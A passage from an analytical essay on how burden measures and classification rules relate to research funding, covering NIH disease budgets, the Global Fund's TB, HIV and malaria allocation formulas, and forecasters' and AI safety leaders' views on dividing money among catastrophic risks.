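| Alzheimer's and other dementias | 1.8% | $2,398m | +4% | +352% |
| Drug use disorders | 5.5% | $1,621m | +58% | +25% |
| Lung cancer | 3.8% | $419m | −7% | +93% |
| Pneumonia | 1.1% | $146m | −3% | +22% |
| COPD | 4.5% | $112m | +4% | +16% |

The NIH spent about $7,300 on HIV for every disability-adjusted life year lost to it in the United States, and $22 for every one lost to COPD. Changes in funding were also almost uncorrelated with changes in burden. Across the 46 diseases the correlation was 0.08, so changes in burden explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in funding changes.

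This doesn't prove that the NIH ignores burden. Its 2008 budget may already have reflected the burden of earlier years, and successful research can reduce a disease's burden, which makes the spending look misplaced afterwards. Some research also helps people with other diseases. Work on HIV drugs, for example, led to treatments for hepatitis C. Scientists may also have better ideas about one disease than another, although Ballreich and colleagues doubt that the same diseases would stay the most promising for 11 years or more.

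Congress has tried to tie the money more closely to burden. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) reports that DALYs explained 39 per cent of the variation in 1996 funding. It also reports that in 1998, at the request of Congress, the Institute of Medicine reviewed how the NIH set priorities and recommended more attention to burden. The 29 per cent for 2019 gives no sign that this worked, though it covers more diseases than the 1996 figure. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* found 31 per cent for 38 disease categories in 2017 and described this as a sign of proportionate allocation. That seems generous, because more than two-thirds of the variation has some other explanation.

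Other methods give lower figures. In *Persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, Carter and Gevorkian (2024) tried five measures of burden, including deaths and the number of people with each disease, for 26 conditions other than HIV. In 2019 none of the five explained more than about 5 per cent of the variation in funding. Carter and Gevorkian compared plain percentages, whereas Ballreich and colleagues took logarithms, which stop a few very large budgets from dominating the result. The logarithms and the different list of diseases probably account for most of the gap.

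These results allow a rough estimate of how a change in coding rules could affect a research budget. ICD-10 cut recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia by about 30 per cent. If a similar rule cut pneumonia's measured burden by the same proportion, and the 2019 relationship were entirely causal, pneumonia funding would fall by about 18 per cent. That is $26 million a year, or less than 0.1 per cent of the NIH budget. Once Ballreich and colleagues accounted for past funding and burden, they could no longer distinguish the effect of current burden from zero. But their estimate was so imprecise that it is compatible with anything from a small rise in pneumonia funding to a cut of about 40 per cent.

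### Money that changed the labels

ICD-10's new coding rules raised the number of deaths recorded under Alzheimer's disease by more than half, and NIH funding for dementia later more than quadrupled, but the coding change does not seem to have caused the increase in funding. The rules took effect in 1999, and Carter and Gevorkian date the surge in funding to a deliberate decision by the US government in 2016. The burden figures also combine Alzheimer's with other dementias, so moving a death from one kind of dementia to another would not affect them. That combined burden had hardly changed as a share of the total.

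Carter and Gevorkian report that some researchers responded to the new money by mentioning Alzheimer's in grants that had little to do with it. A later count of grants by subject would therefore have overstated how much Alzheimer's research scientists were doing. Here the budget changed the classification, but a correlation between the two would not show which changed first.

The same could happen in AI safety. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an international body to watch for signs that people are losing control of AI systems. It recommends philanthropic foundations as the main funders because they can be independent of AI companies. But it warns that these foundations, most of them in the United States, have their own assumptions about the nature and timing of AI risk, which could affect what the body monitors. If funders who worry about loss of control pay to search for it, the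 resulting database will contain more loss-of-control incidents, and their share of all recorded incidents will rise.

### The Global Fund's three diseases

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria divides its money among the three diseases before dividing it among countries. An independent evaluation for the Global Fund (2024) compared this division with several measures of harm.

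| | HIV | Tuberculosis (TB) | Malaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2022 | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| DALYs, 2019, WHO estimates | 29% | 47% | 24% |
| DALYs, 2019, Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Funding up to $12 billion, 2023–2025 | 50% | 18% | 32% |

TB's share of the deaths had risen from 40 per cent in 2009, largely because HIV drugs were saving many lives. According to Devex's *The battle for limited Global Fund resources*, civil society groups argued that TB should get more money because it kills more people than either of the other two diseases, and called its small portion of the funding "discriminatory".

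The argument had some success. In 2021 the fund's board cited TB's growing share of deaths when it raised TB's portion from 18 to 25 per cent, but only for money above $12 billion. The Global Fund's *Allocation Methodology for Grant Cycle 8* (2024) gives a total of $13.128 billion for 2023–2025, so the higher rate applied to $1.128 billion. This gave TB an extra $79 million, or 0.6 per cent of the total.

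For 2026–2028 the board agreed to a larger change, again with a threshold. TB gets 18.6 per cent if the fund has $12 billion or less. If it has between $12 billion and $17 billion, and *a* is the amount in billions, TB's percentage is

3.24 + 1.28*a*,

which reaches 25 per cent at $17 billion, while HIV's portion falls from 49.6 to 40 per cent. But the Global Fund (2026) had only $10.783 billion to allocate, 17.9 per cent less than in the previous cycle. TB's portion therefore stayed at 18.6 per cent, and its money fell from about $2.4 billion to about $2.0 billion. The Global Fund's *Description of the Grant Cycle 8 Allocation Methodology* (2026) adds that staff used 1 per cent of the total to limit cuts to malaria programmes in poorer countries.

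This is the clearest case so far of a share changing a funding decision. The board cited TB's share of deaths as its reason, and the change in the formula is on record. However, the share had changed because the pattern of deaths changed, not because of a new precedence rule.

A precedence rule seems to have affected the figures the board saw. The evaluation's percentages, together with the 608,000 malaria deaths in the board's paper, imply about 1.1 million TB deaths in 2022, whereas Devex gives 1.3 million. The other roughly 200,000 were probably people who also had HIV, whose deaths the ICD assigns to HIV. If TB took priority instead, it would account for about 55 per cent of the deaths and HIV for about 18. Campaigners for TB would have a stronger case, but nobody can say how much more money they would have received, because TB's 47 per cent share of deaths was already far above its share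 of the funding.

The choice of data could matter even more. WHO and IHME make separate estimates for HIV and TB. TB accounts for 47 per cent of the burden in WHO's estimates and 33 per cent in IHME's. If the fund had divided its $10.783 billion strictly by DALYs, switching between the two sets of estimates would have moved $1.5 billion.

There are good reasons not to divide the money by deaths. People with HIV need drugs for life, so a successful programme reduces deaths but still has to pay for the treatment that prevents them. In 2024 the fund estimated that HIV programmes needed at least $5.4 billion to keep essential services running. Their 49.6 per cent share of the new total is $5.35 billion, just short of that. At 27 per cent, HIV's share of deaths, they would get $2.9 billion, and many patients could lose their treatment.

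Advocates for TB funding can also make a case that doesn't depend on deaths. The Global Fund provides 76 per cent of international funding for TB, 65 per cent for malaria and 28 per cent for HIV, so a TB programme that loses its grant has less other international funding to draw on. Campaigners may find this a better argument than the death toll for showing what an extra dollar would achieve.

### How forecasters would divide the money

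The XPT asked its participants about money as well as risk. According to Hadshar, they answered three questions before the tournament and again afterwards:

- How would they divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk?
- How would they divide the time of 100 new researchers?
- How would they divide $50 billion for avoiding catastrophic risks if nobody were spending anything on them yet?

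Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest allocation on every question, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI one.

Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. A simple model shows how that can make sense. Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a risk removes the same fraction of it, whichever risk it is. If *p* is the size of the risk and *x* is current spending, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to *p*/*x*. Someone who starts with nothing spent should divide the budget in proportion to *p*. With the superforecasters' estimates and invented figures for current spending, this gives:

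| | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 2.13% |
| Current spending (invented) | $1,000m | $100m |
| Relative value of an extra dollar | 1 | 5.3 |
| Best share of a budget that starts from nothing | 65% | 35% |

A forecaster who accepted these numbers would give the extra $10,000 to AI and most of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. If an analyst moves a quarter of the nuclear risk to AI, and the forecasters had not already included it in their AI estimate, nuclear risk falls to 3.00 per cent and AI risk rises to 3.13 per cent. AI would then get the larger part of the $50 billion, and the extra $10,000 would still go to AI. In this example, the precedence rule changes how the $50 billion would be divided if nothing were already being spent on either risk, but it doesn't change the next grant, because the difference in current spending outweighs the difference in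 risk. The rule could change the next grant if current spending on the two risks were similar.

Another possible explanation is that the $10,000 question was about existential risk, while the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk. The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, so they could have favoured AI on the $10,000 question without considering who was underfunded. But that doesn't explain why they put AI first on the $50 billion question before the tournament. Their views may have shifted during the debate, or the two surveys may have had different respondents.

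It is also unclear whether superforecasters' or experts' priorities deserve more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well overall on the questions settled by mid-2025, but none of those questions tested whether a dollar does more good in one field than in another.

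### What AI safety leaders want more of

In February 2026, before a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, the organisers asked attendees whether their community should put more or fewer resources into various risks "on the current margin". Attendees answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), and 59 agreed to have their answers published.

AI-enabled human takeover, for example by a permanent authoritarian government, had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 people wanted more or much more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Most of that slight lean towards cutting came from people who expected that AI would not be able to do over 90 per cent of today's jobs until after 2032. Those who expected this sooner leaned towards spending more on misalignment.

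These scores show where respondents want more or less spending, which can differ from where they see the most risk. A leader who thinks misalignment is the greatest danger can still vote to reduce spending on it if many people already work on it and few work on preventing a coup. One respondent wrote that their answers were mainly about which problems were most neglected. Another wanted less of the community's attention on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it, but thought the same agencies might make an authoritarian takeover more likely.

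The wording can be read in at least two ways, as a critic pointed out when the results came out. Some people may have assumed that the total could grow and voted for more funding for every risk. Others may have assumed a fixed total, so that more for one risk meant less for another. An average of −0.14 could come from a group that mildly disapproves of misalignment work, or from one that approves of it but took money from it to fund other risks.

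The same critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, which the critic guessed represented about 30 per cent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Several widely read memos for the summit had also argued for more work on human takeover. An organiser accepted that the memos had an effect but thought it was smaller than the critic implied, since many people had probably answered before reading them and had thought about the question long before. Another critic complained that the summit was too large for everyone to count as a leader, and listed schools of thought that it might have underrepresented, including campaigners for a pause in AI development.

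These objections make the survey a poor guide to what the whole field believes. It is better evidence about people close to funding and hiring decisions, but even they may be unable to fund the work they prefer. There was broad agreement in memos from the summit that AI safety was short of talented people, not money. If so, funders might offer more grants for a neglected risk and find nobody suitable to receive them.

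### When a heading becomes a budget line

The forecasters and leaders described what they would like to happen, but neither survey recorded how much funders spend on misalignment, misuse or structural risk. Spending totals would also need their own precedence rule, because many grants address more than one risk. Ballreich and colleagues mention the same difficulty with medical research, where a study of breast cancer in people with diabetes fits two diseases. If a $6 million grant for protecting AI models from theft appears under both misuse and misalignment, adding the two totals counts it as $12 million.

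A project can also go unfunded because its benefits are split between two budget lines. Suppose a foundation has separate programmes for misuse and misalignment, and each funds projects that produce at least one unit of benefit per $1 million. The $6 million security project would produce four units of benefit against misuse and four against misalignment, which together exceed the threshold. But each programme compares only its own four units with the full $6 million and rejects the project. If they split the cost, each would pay $3 million for four units, which also exceeds the threshold.

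*Misalignment or misuse?* describes a harder case, in which work that helps one programme may set back another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose "worst-case AI safety", a search for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving people fine enough control over AI systems to misuse them. A misalignment programme that counted only reductions in misalignment would have no reason to prefer this to a cheaper technique that made misuse easier. They add that an alignment technique may be worth using even if it increases misuse, depending on the size of each effect. Someone responsible for both risks has to make that comparison.

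The Global Fund has faced this problem for years. It divides its money among HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, but stronger clinics, laboratories and supply chains help patients with all three. The 2024 evaluation found that this division encouraged a "siloed approach" that could harm integrated work. Countries may move money between diseases or into separate grants for health systems, but only 32 of 123 moved any in 2020–2022. Together they moved a net $250 million into the health system grants, which suggests that the original division had left health systems short of money.

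The evaluators considered giving health systems a fourth share but decided against it, because there was no good measure of need for setting its size and it would have created another silo. They preferred to give each country its own target for spending on health systems. An AI safety funder could similarly set a target for work on mixed threats across its existing programmes, although it would still have to decide which projects counted.

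None of the AI taxonomies, databases, forecasts and surveys discussed so far shows whether changing a precedence rule changes spending. A funder could test part of this effect by calculating risk shares for one set of threat scenarios under two rules and showing each version to a randomly chosen half of its grant-makers. They would then rank the threats by urgency and divide a sum of money among them. If the two groups ranked the threats differently but divided the money in the same way, the rule would have changed their beliefs but not their budgets. The money would need to be real, because reallocating imaginary money is easier than ending a grant that pays people's salaries.
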